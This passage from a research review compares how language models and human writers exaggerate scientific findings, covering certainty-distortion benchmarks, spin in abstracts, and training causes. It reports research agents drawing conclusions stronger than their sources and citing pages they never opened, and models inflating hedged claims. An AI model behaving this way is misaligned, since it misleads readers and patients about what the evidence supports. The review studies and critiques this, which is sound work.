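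Some of the faults were exaggerations. ChatGPT called studies "groundbreaking" so often that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word. It also sometimes confused correlation with causation. One paper reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT's suggested headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." It did better with review articles, which Eisenstadt attributes to their authors having already interpreted the research.

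The writers knew which summaries were their own, and they were judging a tool that many people expected to replace them. Eisenstadt defended this arrangement to The Last Word on Nothing, saying that the team was busy and that only someone who knew the paper would notice a missing sample size or a failure to mention mice. That is a fair point, but a second writer who had read the paper could have noticed the same omissions without knowing who wrote each summary.

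More importantly, the published accounts give no count of exaggerated claims in either set of summaries. The human summaries probably contained some, since *Science* was among the eight journals whose 2011 press releases exaggerated causal claims 21% of the time. ChatGPT's headline is a clear example of the same fault, but Eisenstadt says only that such errors came up "a few times". The team also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

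### One-line summaries by researchers and models

Much larger samples of human and model summaries exist, though nobody has used them to study exaggeration. Some review articles include brief comments on important papers in their reference lists. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) used these comments to collect 35,626 pairs of abstracts and one-line human summaries, mostly in biology and medicine. The study showed five models (Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3) a few examples, then gave them each abstract with the length of the human summary as a target.

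| Measure | Researchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 25 words | 29 to 153 words |
| Words that are not in the abstract | 46% | 33% to 40% |
| School grade needed to read it (Flesch–Kincaid) | 15 | 18 to 24 |

The models stuck more closely to the abstract's vocabulary than the researchers did, and their summaries were harder to read. Sticking to the vocabulary doesn't show that the models are more faithful, because a writer can exaggerate a claim with few new words, or with none by deleting "may". If a model turned the gardening abstract into "Weekly gardening lowers rate of falls", the only new word would be "lowers", but the claim would rise from level 3 to level 7.

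The researchers may also have read the full papers, while the models saw only abstracts, and some of the researchers' comments are more opinion than summary. Still, both wrote about the same papers in the same format, with the same target length. Grading a few hundred of the pairs for causal claims and generics would give a fairer comparison than any published so far, at least for researchers writing for other researchers.

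### Research agents that drop qualifications

Newer systems called research agents search for sources themselves and write a report with citations, rather than only summarizing a text the user supplies. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of them, including systems built on several 2026 models, for "smoothing", which means drawing a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify.

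Their method uses language models at every step. The first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, a second model searches the cited documents for support, and a third searches them for limits and contrary findings. A judging model then compares the conclusion with this evidence and scores it from one (no smoothing) to five. The researchers treat a score of three or more as materially misleading.

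On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions with such a score was:

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's here, the reverse of the usual order in 2025. The models, task and measure all differed, so neither result is a good reason to trust one company's models in general.

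The rates may be too high. A person who scored a sample of 73 claims agreed with only 62% of the judging model's scores of three or more. Two people scoring the same claims gave the same score 58% of the time, so the claims are hard for people to score too.

Some of the smoothing occurred because the models didn't read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on excerpts in the search results, which may leave out a study's qualifications. When the researchers gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced smoothing much less.

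Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the agents dropped more qualifications when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, seemingly to justify a choice. A human expert asked the same question might do so too. The researchers scored only the agents' reports, so their results show that recent models still overstate evidence, but not whether they do it more than people.

### The missing comparison

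Each of these studies lacks something that a fair comparison with press officers would need:

| Study | Human comparator | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee, articles | Experts writing for clinicians | Generalized conclusions |
| Eisenstadt | Press officers, who were also the judges | Quality and fit with the team's style |
| Lyu and Ke | Researchers writing for researchers | Length, wording and readability |
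| Peters and colleagues | Laypeople and experts, as readers only | Ratings of ready-made claims |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | None | Conclusions stronger than the cited evidence |

No published study appears to have graded model summaries and press releases about the same papers on one scale. No one seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test with the leading models of late 2026 either.

Sumner and colleagues have already done half the work for the first comparison by grading hundreds of papers and their press releases by hand. Researchers could ask current models to write releases about the same papers, at the same length and for the same reporters, and have coders grade them without knowing who wrote them. However, the original releases and news stories may have been in the models' pretraining data. Using papers published after a model's training data ends would avoid this problem,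 but coders would also have to grade the human-written releases for those papers.

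## Model rewrites and human news scored by the same measure

Belem and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, though they studied news writers instead of press officers and single sentences instead of whole summaries. They asked language models to rewrite 397 scientific findings, then used one judging model to score both the rewrites and real news sentences about the same findings. The models' news-style rewrites changed a finding's certainty in 44–75% of cases, compared with 24% for the human news. The measure counts losses of certainty as well as gains, so these figures don't show that models exaggerate two or three times as often as journalists.

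### The findings, the prompts and the judge

The findings come from SPICED, Wright and colleagues' collection of matched sentences from papers, news stories and tweets in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science. Belem and colleagues kept one-sentence findings whose news counterpart scored at least four out of five for reporting the same information.

Each model rewrote every finding in two ways. One prompt asked for a one-sentence paraphrase that avoided copying phrases from the original. The other told the model to imagine being a *New York Times* journalist and rewrite the finding as one sentence suitable for publication. For contrast with science news, the models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, and also simplified them for patients. Half of these sentences were chosen because they expressed doubt.

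OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged each pair twice, once in each order. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". If its two answers favoured the same sentence but one was stronger, the weaker answer counted. If they favoured different sentences, the pair counted as unchanged.

The researchers first tested the judge on artificial pairs with controlled levels of certainty. It detected 99 of 100 reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, labeling nine as increases and four as reductions. The test used an earlier version of the prompt with three possible answers, but it suggests that some of the distortion in the main results is the judge's error.

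They then compared the judge with people. After excluding nine participants for inattention or other problems, they had answers from 129 people, who each compared the sentences in 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The participants often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of only about 0.25. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the participants' average answer, whereas a typical participant's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge is therefore a better guide to average opinion than a single reader, though far from perfect.

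The judge can also be inconsistent. Two radiology sentences described a problem that "would be difficult to exclude". One model rewrote this as "hard to rule out", which the judge scored as slightly less certain. Another rewrite used "difficult to determine", which the judge scored as clearly more certain. The researchers chose these examples because an older classifier had disagreed with the judge, so they are probably not typical.

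A more important limitation for the comparison with journalists is that nobody checked the judge against people's opinions of human-written news. All 240 pairs contained a model's rewrite.

### How often the models changed certainty

The table gives the share of rewrites that were either more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
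|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Every model changed certainty more often when writing as a journalist, but the increase ranged from about five percentage points for Llama to 27 for Claude. One paper reported that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase in its news version, while Claude began with "Scientists have discovered". Paraphrases could change a claim more subtly. Another paper reported that three in four participants "perceived" advertisements to breach an industry code, but Claude wrote that they "identified" advertisements as violating it, which implies that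 the participants were right.

The models changed radiology sentences less often than science sentences, even though the radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges and similar expressions per 100 words. Belem and colleagues suggest that genre and the models' familiarity with general scientific claims may explain this, but the prompts also differed. Only the prompt for paraphrasing findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which forced the models to reword more. The prompt for simplifying radiology sentences required them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, whereas the journalist prompt had neither requirement. Some of the gap may therefore come from the instructions.

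Shortening explains only part of the distortion. Several models added certainty in 45–55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. These rates are close to those for Claude Haiku 4.5 (49.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (48.6%) across rewrites of every length. Writing as a journalist also had a separate effect in a statistical analysis that controlled for length, similarity of meaning and which model wrote the text.

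Each model then paraphrased its own output, up to five rounds in all, and the judge compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but certainty kept rising in the radiology paraphrases. Claude's were more certain than the original in 20% of cases after one round and 40% after five. Losses of certainty stayed roughly level for all the models. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became a statement that the effusions "may be present", and then that they "are present".

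A likely reason is that a lost hedge is hard to recover. A model can drop the "may" from "may be present" at any step, and the next step then starts from "are present", with no sign that the radiologist was unsure. The same could happen when a chatbot summarizes a news story based on a press release. However, the experiment passed text from a model to itself and had no chain of human writers for comparison.

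They also tested longer texts, using 500 abstracts published in 2020, which people almost certainly wrote. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized it in one sentence. Only 15–25% of the claims changed in certainty, but the changes were much more one-sided than in the single-sentence test. Increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by about three to one for OpenAI's smallest model and by more than ten to one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These tasks are closer to what people ask chatbots to do, so the single-sentence results may understate how strongly models tend to add certainty. The judge's task was also harder because it first had to find the matching claims, and the researchers didn't validate it against people on this task.

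### Why the human rate is only a rough guide

The human news sentences changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, or about 95 of the 397. Every model that rewrote the findings as news had a higher rate, and the lowest was 39.5%, for GPT-5.4 mini. But Belem and colleagues call this a "magnitude check rather than a controlled human–LM comparison", because the journalists may have had different aims and worked from more than a single sentence.

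Wright and colleagues paired the sentences after the news stories were written, drawing from anywhere in the paper and the story, so a news sentence may not be a rewrite of the sentence it was paired with. A news sentence based on a confident abstract could be paired with a more cautious passage, which could make the human rate too high.

Other features of the sample probably make the figure for human news too low. Belem and colleagues kept only closely matched pairs, which excluded the loosest human retellings, but they didn't filter the models' rewrites in the same way. The effect is hard to estimate because the matching score wasn't designed to measure certainty. Wright and colleagues told their raters that two sentences could get the top score even if one was more certain or made a stronger claim. Their example paired "Overconsumption of sugar leads to diabetes" with a sentence saying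 that a link was likely.

SPICED also contains near-copies, pairs with almost the same wording, which Wright and colleagues automatically gave the top score. Belem and colleagues describe no step to remove them. The models therefore had to rewrite sentences that journalists could copy without any risk of distortion. The news sources also include sites that republish press releases, which stay closer to the papers, whereas the models were told to write in the style of a general newspaper.

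### Gains and losses of certainty

Only gains in certainty count as exaggeration, and Belem and colleagues don't report how many of the human changes were gains. Since gains can't outnumber changes, at most 23.9% of the human news sentences made the finding more certain. Any model with a higher rate of gains therefore exceeded the human rate on this measure.

The researchers report gains for eight models that rewrote the findings as news. Subtracting the gains from all changes gives the losses.

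| Writer | More certain | Less certain | Gains minus losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | +24.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | +21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | +13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | −9.3 |
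| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | −15.9 |
| Human news | At most 23.9% | At most 23.9% | Not reported |

All five Claude and Gemini models raised certainty more often than the human news could have. The smallest gap, 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, is larger than chance would usually produce with 397 findings. This breakdown omits Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but the published average for the five original models implies that these two raised certainty in an average of about 39% of cases.

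The near-copies could affect the comparison more than chance could. If a quarter of the human sentences were near-copies with no change in certainty, all the human changes would fall among the other three-quarters, where the rate would be about 32%, level with Opus. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are much less sensitive to near-copies. Excluding them would erase either model's lead only if they made up more than half of the human sentences and every change in the rest were a gain in certainty.

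The three GPT models raised certainty less often than the 23.9% upper limit on the human rate, but the true human rate could be well below that limit, so this doesn't show that the models exaggerate less than journalists. Wührl and colleagues found about 33 gains in certainty for every 27 losses in human news and tweets. If the changes in Belem's human sample split the same way, about 13% of the sentences would have gained certainty, which is close to the 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

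GPT-5.4 made findings less certain in 31.0% of cases, which is more often than the human news changed certainty at all. For several other models, the two rates were about equal. So part of the gap between models and people is probably because models reword more, which moves certainty in both directions. Subtracting losses from gains removes some of this effect, and by that stricter test only Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly leans further towards certainty than the human news could have.

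Rewording alone would not explain why most models lean toward greater certainty. The researchers ranked the findings by certainty and compared the 100 least certain with the 100 most certain. Except for Llama, the five original models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings but lowered the certainty of only 10–35% of the most certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings. A Gemini paraphrase changed one paper's "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

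In news rewriting, the two larger GPT models lowered certainty more often than they raised it, so Belem and colleagues' conclusion that their results reveal "a general bias toward inflating expressed certainty" is too broad for that task. Increases in certainty became steadily less common from Claude Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty slightly more often than the smaller Gemini model. GPT-5.4's tendency to lower certainty didn't extend to radiology, where it changed the certainty of only 19.0% of the sentences it paraphrased, but nearly all of those changes (16.2% of all the sentences) were increases.

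The judge is a GPT model, so it might favour other GPT models. Belem and colleagues checked this with an older classifier trained on human ratings that Wührl and colleagues had collected. GPT-5.4 nano and mini still had the lowest rates of distortion in news rewriting, and mini still lowered certainty more often than it raised it. But the classifier found increased certainty in only 24.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's news rewrites, half the judge's figure. A lower figure was likely because the classifier scores each sentence separately and had missed many increases in the artificial pairs. Belem and colleagues don't report the classifier's rate for human-written news, so the comparison with journalists depends on GPT-5.4 mini as the only judge.

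In Wührl and colleagues' study, which used the same collection without the near-copies, people rated certainty directly, and 33.0% of news sentences gained certainty. That is higher than the 23.9% that Belem's judge found for gains and losses together. Some of the difference may be noise, because the raters scored each sentence separately and often disagreed, whereas Belem's judge compared both sentences at once and counted conflicting answers as no change. The 23.9% limit therefore applies only to rates from Belem's judge and should not be compared with model rates from any other measure.

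### Counting only clear changes

Most of the changes were small, so the five original models' rates for news rewriting fell to 4.3–15.6% when Belem and colleagues counted only "Clearly" answers. Four of the five still had 1.4 to 1.8 times as many gains as losses. This count is cautious because it uses the weaker of two answers, so a change had to look clear in both orders.

The researchers give no human rate for clear changes. It could be anywhere from zero to 23.9%, the upper limit for all changes, and every model's rate for clear changes falls within that range. Journalists might change certainty less often than models but more drastically when they do. The evidence that some models exceed the human rate therefore depends on counting slight changes, which readers often disagree about.

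The closest human figures come from Wührl and colleagues, who merged the middle levels of their four-point scale to look for larger shifts. Of the findings that sounded uncertain in the paper, 13% sounded certain in the news story or tweet, and 15% of the certain ones sounded uncertain. These figures suggest that people also make substantial changes, about as often in each direction, but they can't be compared with the 4.3–15.6% because they come from a different scale.

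The threshold that matters depends on the use. A slight change may not matter to someone skimming the news, but a doctor may need to know whether a heart "appears" normal or "is" normal. The rate of clear changes in human-written news should be easy to obtain, because the judge grades every pair on the same five-point scale and would need to score only the 397 news sentences.

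## Whether the exaggeration comes from the paper, the training text or later training

By one judge's count, several Claude and Gemini models strengthened findings more often than journalists did. The models could have learned this from human writing during pretraining or from rewards during post-training. In some overstated summaries, however, the exaggeration began in the paper itself.

### Spin that starts in the paper

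*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are misled by spin in medical abstracts. It used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made the treatment sound beneficial even though the main results were not statistically significant. For an earlier study of human readers, other researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract at about the same length and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A". In one abstract, they changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator to say that it "was not more effective".

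Each of 22 models read both versions and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In the earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers had rated it 0.71 points higher, a smaller gap than any of the models showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts when asked whether they contained spin, but spin still raised its ratings more than it raised the experts'.

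The two versions sometimes differed in content as well as wording. In the example above, the neutral version added death rates and left out a measure on which treatment A had done slightly better, so even an ideal reader might have rated the two differently. Models and experts read the same abstracts, so this can't explain the difference between them, but that difference may exist only because the models used more of the scale.

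The models also rewrote every abstract in plain language for a fifth-grader, and three of them rated the treatments again from these summaries alone. They rated treatments higher when the original abstract had spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. These gaps were close to those for the abstracts themselves, so the summaries seem to have passed on most of the spin. However, no people rated the summaries, and the gap depended more on which model rated a summary than on which model wrote it. In a second test, with 150 abstracts from other medical fields and neutral versions written by GPT-4o, the gaps were only 0.80 to 1.70 points.

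Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether models amplify spin. Their comparison could easily miss amplification because it uses the gap between ratings for the versions with and without spin. GPT-4o mini, for example, rated one treatment 7 from the abstract with spin and 3 from the neutral version. If the summaries of those abstracts had scored 8 and 4, the gap would still have been four points, even though both summaries made the treatment sound better than the abstracts did.

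A model that repeats spin from its source can mislead a patient, but it hasn't exaggerated the source's claims. Repeating spin therefore can't explain the main results of Peters and Chin-Yee or Belem and colleagues, who compared each output with the text the model had received. In both studies, the models strengthened claims most often where the authors had been most careful. Careful claims leave more room for strengthening, but a model that only repeated its source would not have strengthened them.

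Authors aren't equally careful throughout a paper, though, so it matters which part a model reads. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. The final sample was 14,149 articles from eight journals, all published by MDPI. In six journals, the statement was weakest on average in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

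This suggests that a model with access only to the abstract often gets a firmer version of the result than the full paper gives. This matters in practice because some research agents open few of the pages they cite. But Thelwall didn't ask any model to write summaries, and a single model made all the ratings. Thelwall argues that the ratings didn't need to be checked against human readers because the question was how models interpret certainty. That is reasonable for predicting what a model might do, but it doesn't show that human readers would find the abstracts more strongly worded.

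The result also complicates Grawitch's point that researchers go further in their discussions than in their abstracts. In the discussion, they may speculate more widely but state the main result more cautiously. A summary that matches the abstract could therefore be stronger than the discussion on one point and weaker on another. Sumner and colleagues avoided some of this problem by comparing press releases with the strongest statement in either section.

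### What models could learn from human text

If models learned to exaggerate in pretraining, press releases and science news are obvious possible sources, and both are plentiful online. Yu and colleagues collected 64,177 releases from EurekAlert alone, and a developer gathering web pages for a training corpus could easily collect the same ones.

Counting the press releases and science news stories in a training corpus would show how much of this writing a model could have learned from, but not how much it affected the model. Even if they supplied only one word in a thousand, they could still supply most of the passages that retell a study for general readers, which are the most relevant to a request for a news story. Websites also republish one another's stories, so the count would depend on whether the developer had removed duplicates.

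The exaggeration in human news also only partly matches that of models. Reporters often turn correlations into causes, but on average they make findings sound less certain than the papers' abstracts do. If a model learned to add certainty from its training text, it would have to have imitated the bolder reporters or other kinds of writing, such as advertisements or textbooks.

An early study suggested that language models may have inherited people's confusion about hedged claims. Kim, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?*, asked ChatGPT to classify 200 conclusions from medical abstracts. It recognized only about six of the 50 "conditional causal" claims, such as those that say one thing "may" cause another, and labeled most of the rest correlational. Human readers also find these two kinds of claim hard to tell apart.

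But most of the difficulty came from the category's name, "conditional causal", which ChatGPT took to mean causal under certain conditions. When the researchers replaced "conditional" with "possible" in the prompt, ChatGPT recognized 37 of the 50. It still made mistakes, and Kim and colleagues concluded that it may have inherited the confusion. The improvement makes that explanation less convincing, and classifying a hedge is a different task from keeping it in a summary.

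### Training on more scientific text

A more direct test is to train a model on additional text and see how its writing changes. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with versions that developers had trained further on scientific material. Each model wrote 200-word paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts without access to sources. An automatic estimator developed by Pei and Jurgens then scored the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6.

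As a group, the science-tuned models wrote more assertively. The difference was statistically significant but small, as two pairs of models show:

| Model size | General model (Tulu 2) | Science-tuned model (SciTulu) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.765 | 4.821 | 0.056 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4.793 | 4.802 | 0.009 |

Each model's scores typically varied by 0.16 to 0.19 from one paragraph to another. The difference is about a third of that variation for the smaller pair and about a twentieth for the larger pair.

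Abu Ahmad and colleagues also measured the average probability each model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) it chose. They report that the science-tuned models were less confident by this measure, even though their wording was more assertive. That holds for the smaller SciTulu, which averaged about 80%, compared with 85% for Tulu 2. But in the larger pair, the science-tuned model was more confident, at 84% against 81%.

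The estimator may also have missed some of the difference in wording. Belem and colleagues edited sentences to make them more or less certain, then tested related classifiers by Pei and Jurgens on them. The classifiers for framing and probability detected the reductions in certainty but barely registered the increases. For example, changing "demonstrate" to "definitively prove" raised the certainty score only from 0.989 to 0.998, because the original was already near the maximum of 1. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used an estimator with a different scale, so it may not have exactly the same weakness, but a small difference in its scores could still reflect a larger difference in wording.

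Even a large gap would be weak evidence about press releases, because the developers had tuned the models on scientific publications, whose authors generally hedge, and the models wrote from memory instead of summarizing a paper. The general models also weren't strictly base models. Tulu 2, for instance, was already an assistant. The study shows that further training on scientific material doesn't necessarily make a model write more cautiously, but it can't show where exaggeration in summaries comes from.

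A model might also drop "may" from a claim because its training text presented the claim as settled. But Belem and colleagues found no sign that models strengthen the claims they support when asked directly. The correlation between a model's support for a claim and the change in certainty was about −0.1, and it should have been clearly positive if support were driving the changes. A model's answer to a direct question may not capture everything that influences its writing, but support for a claim is unlikely to be the main reason a model strengthens it.

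### What changes in later training

The best-known evidence that post-training increases confident wording is *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to three GPT-3 models: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained with human preferences. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain", and the third did the reverse. The researchers found a similar reversal between the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, although that comparison can't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of training with preferences.

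Most of the prompts told the models to say how certain they were, because they rarely did so otherwise. The experiment therefore measured which expressions of certainty a model chose when it had to use them. A model summarizing a paper instead has to keep or drop a hedge that is already there.

The reward model and human preference data in the same study both favoured plain statements over hedged ones, which suggests why training might lead a model to drop hedges. Plain statements also sound confident to readers, so rewarding them can make answers seem more certain without adding emphatic words. When 25 people saw only the opening words of a chatbot's answers to hard trivia questions, they were willing to rely on nearly 90% of the plain openings, about the same share as for emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

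Fein and colleagues later found the same penalty for hedges in four other reward models, which supports part of this account. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou's results as a possible explanation for their own, but acknowledge that Zhou's results don't establish post-training as the cause.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that later training could also do harm through catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new disrupts an older skill. A model might become worse at keeping track of doses, time limits and other details, and so make broader claims without being rewarded for them. This could explain missing details, including the quantities lost when a quantified claim becomes a generic, which was the most common change they found. It is a less natural explanation for changes from past to present tense, because those don't require the model to forget anything in the paper.

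### Preferences that favour hedging

Post-training doesn't always favour confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment with 96 answers to questions about images. The researchers added hedges, such as changing "there is" to "there appears to be", and also added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three AI judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average, although the underlying claims about the images were the same. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from hedging.

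The same team examined a larger set of image questions for which AI judges had chosen the better answer in each pair. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This ratio doesn't show how often the judges chose the more hedged answer, and the preferred answers may also have been longer, with more room for hedges. Still, after training on these preferences, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

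In the human preference data from 2024, hedges were about 11% less common in the preferred answers. The two datasets differ in too many ways to show that AI judges favor hedges and people don't: one has questions about images and the other mostly has text, and the researchers counted hedges differently. The difference in tasks alone might explain the contrast. If a model mistakes a dog for a wolf, "there appears to be a wolf" is a less serious error than "there is a wolf", so a judge looking for errors might prefer the hedge. But a hedged answer is less useful to someone who wants to know a capital city.

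A judge of summaries should check each hedge against the source, but the judge doesn't do this in either case. Depending on whether the judge prefers hedges or plain statements, a summary could become more cautious or more confident than its source.

### Decoding as a clue

If a model only copied exaggeration from a minority of human writing, its most probable wording should usually be faithful to the paper. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at every step, should then reduce exaggeration. If it increases exaggeration instead, the model may have a stronger tendency to exaggerate than the people it learned from.

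Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion in rewrites of scientific findings rose by 9–20% with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next word. Their usual setting selected words with some randomness, at a temperature of 1 and with the least probable words excluded. The increase was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, and most of the additional changes made the findings more certain.

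Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite with their measure. They collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and estimated that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 had contained a generalized conclusion, about 19% of those at 0 would have.

The studies used mostly different models and compared temperature 0 with different settings. But the differences in their measures alone could produce opposite results, even for a single model that only imitated people.

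A model can overstate certainty more often than its training text does, because there are more ways to express doubt than to state something plainly. Suppose that people retelling a tentative finding write "is" 30% of the time, "may be" 25%, "might be" 20%, "could be" 15% and "seems to be" 10%. They keep the doubt in 70% of cases, and so would a model that copied those frequencies at a temperature of 1. But greedy decoding always selects the most likely option, so the model would write "is" and exaggerate every time, even if its training never rewarded confidence.

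With tense, a writer mostly chooses between past and present, so the options don't split up in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee also scored whole summaries, and one present-tense conclusion was enough for a summary to count. If each summary had five conclusions, each with an independent 20% chance of being in the present tense, 67% of summaries would contain at least one in the present tense. Greedy decoding would choose the past tense every time, so the rate would fall to zero. Even LLaMA 3.3 70B's rate of 89% on medical abstracts could arise from a 36% chance in each of five conclusions.

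Real summaries are more complicated than this, because one choice of tense affects the next. Nobody has tested this explanation, but scoring the same outputs with both measures would be a simple test. Until someone does that, the rise that Belem and colleagues found shows that random word choice isn't the cause of certainty distortion, but it doesn't show that models have gone beyond imitating people.

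### An experiment that could decide it

The evidence so far comes from different models doing different tasks. A better experiment would give the same papers and instructions to people and to models from several stages of training. Belem and colleagues call for part of this, a comparison of people and models given the same claims and instructions.

OLMo 2 is an open model family whose training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, are public. Researchers could have the base model, the version trained on example answers, the version trained on preferences and the finished assistant all summarize the same abstracts. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so its prompt would have to show a few abstracts with their summaries before the new abstract. Every version should get the same examples, and the researchers should repeat the test with different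 ones, because a model might copy the examples' tone.

To test the influence of press releases, researchers would train two more models from scratch, one on ordinary training text and the other on the same text with press releases and science news replaced by an equal amount of other writing. Removing only the pages from sites such as EurekAlert wouldn't be enough, since newspapers and blogs repeat the same sentences. Training two large models would be expensive, so the researchers would probably use smaller ones, provided they could still summarize an abstract competently.

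The human writers should include press officers and reporters. They should work from the same abstract as the models, write to the same length, and use no other sources or chatbots. The papers should be newer than the models' training text. Some abstracts could come in two versions, with and without spin, so that coders could tell whether a writer repeated the abstract's exaggeration or added more.

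Coders would grade each summary's causal claims, generalized conclusions and changes in certainty without knowing who wrote it, recording gains and losses separately. The models should write one set of summaries at a temperature of 1 with no words excluded, so that their word choices reflect the probabilities they learned, and another set with greedy decoding. About 370 summaries from each writer or model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between exaggeration rates of 33% and 43%.

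The table shows how to interpret some possible results, using invented rates of exaggeration. For simplicity, it assumes that the ordinary base model in the retraining test behaves like the published one.

| People | Base model | Base model without press releases and science news | Finished assistant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 15% | 33% | The model learned much of the habit from press releases and science news |
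| 33% | 33% | 33% | 58% | The model learned the habit from other text, and later training increased it |
| 33% | 15% | 15% | 58% | Later training produced most of it |
| 33% | 58% | 58% | 58% | Pretraining produced it, but press releases and science news were not needed |

If exaggeration rises during later training, researchers could test the checkpoints between the base model and the assistant to narrow down when it rises. If it rises after training on example answers, they could check whether the examples themselves exaggerate. If it rises only after preference training, they could give the reward model pairs of summaries that differ by a single hedge and see which it scores higher.

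## Which remedies fit which explanation

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose remedies without knowing the main cause. They can change the text a model learns from, the rewards in post-training, the instructions that accompany a request, or the draft the model produces.

Inheritance and amplification multiply each other, so a remedy for either should help when both are present. In the earlier example, a base model exaggerated in 33% of its summaries, and a reward raised the rate to 58%. If cleaner training text had cut the base model's rate to 15%, the same reward would have raised it to only 32%. Removing the reward's bias instead would have returned the rate to 33%, and doing both would have lowered it to 15%. Neither change would stop a model from repeating a claim that the paper itself overstates.

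### Cleaning the training text

If models learned to exaggerate from press releases and science news, developers could remove the exaggerated ones from the training data, give them less weight, or label them so that a model learns to tell them from faithful ones. With labelling, the model could still learn other things from them, such as how to explain a technical result in plain words. All three remedies should help much less if post-training causes most of the exaggeration, and none would address a release that faithfully repeats an overstated abstract. No published study appears to have tested any of them on exaggeration.

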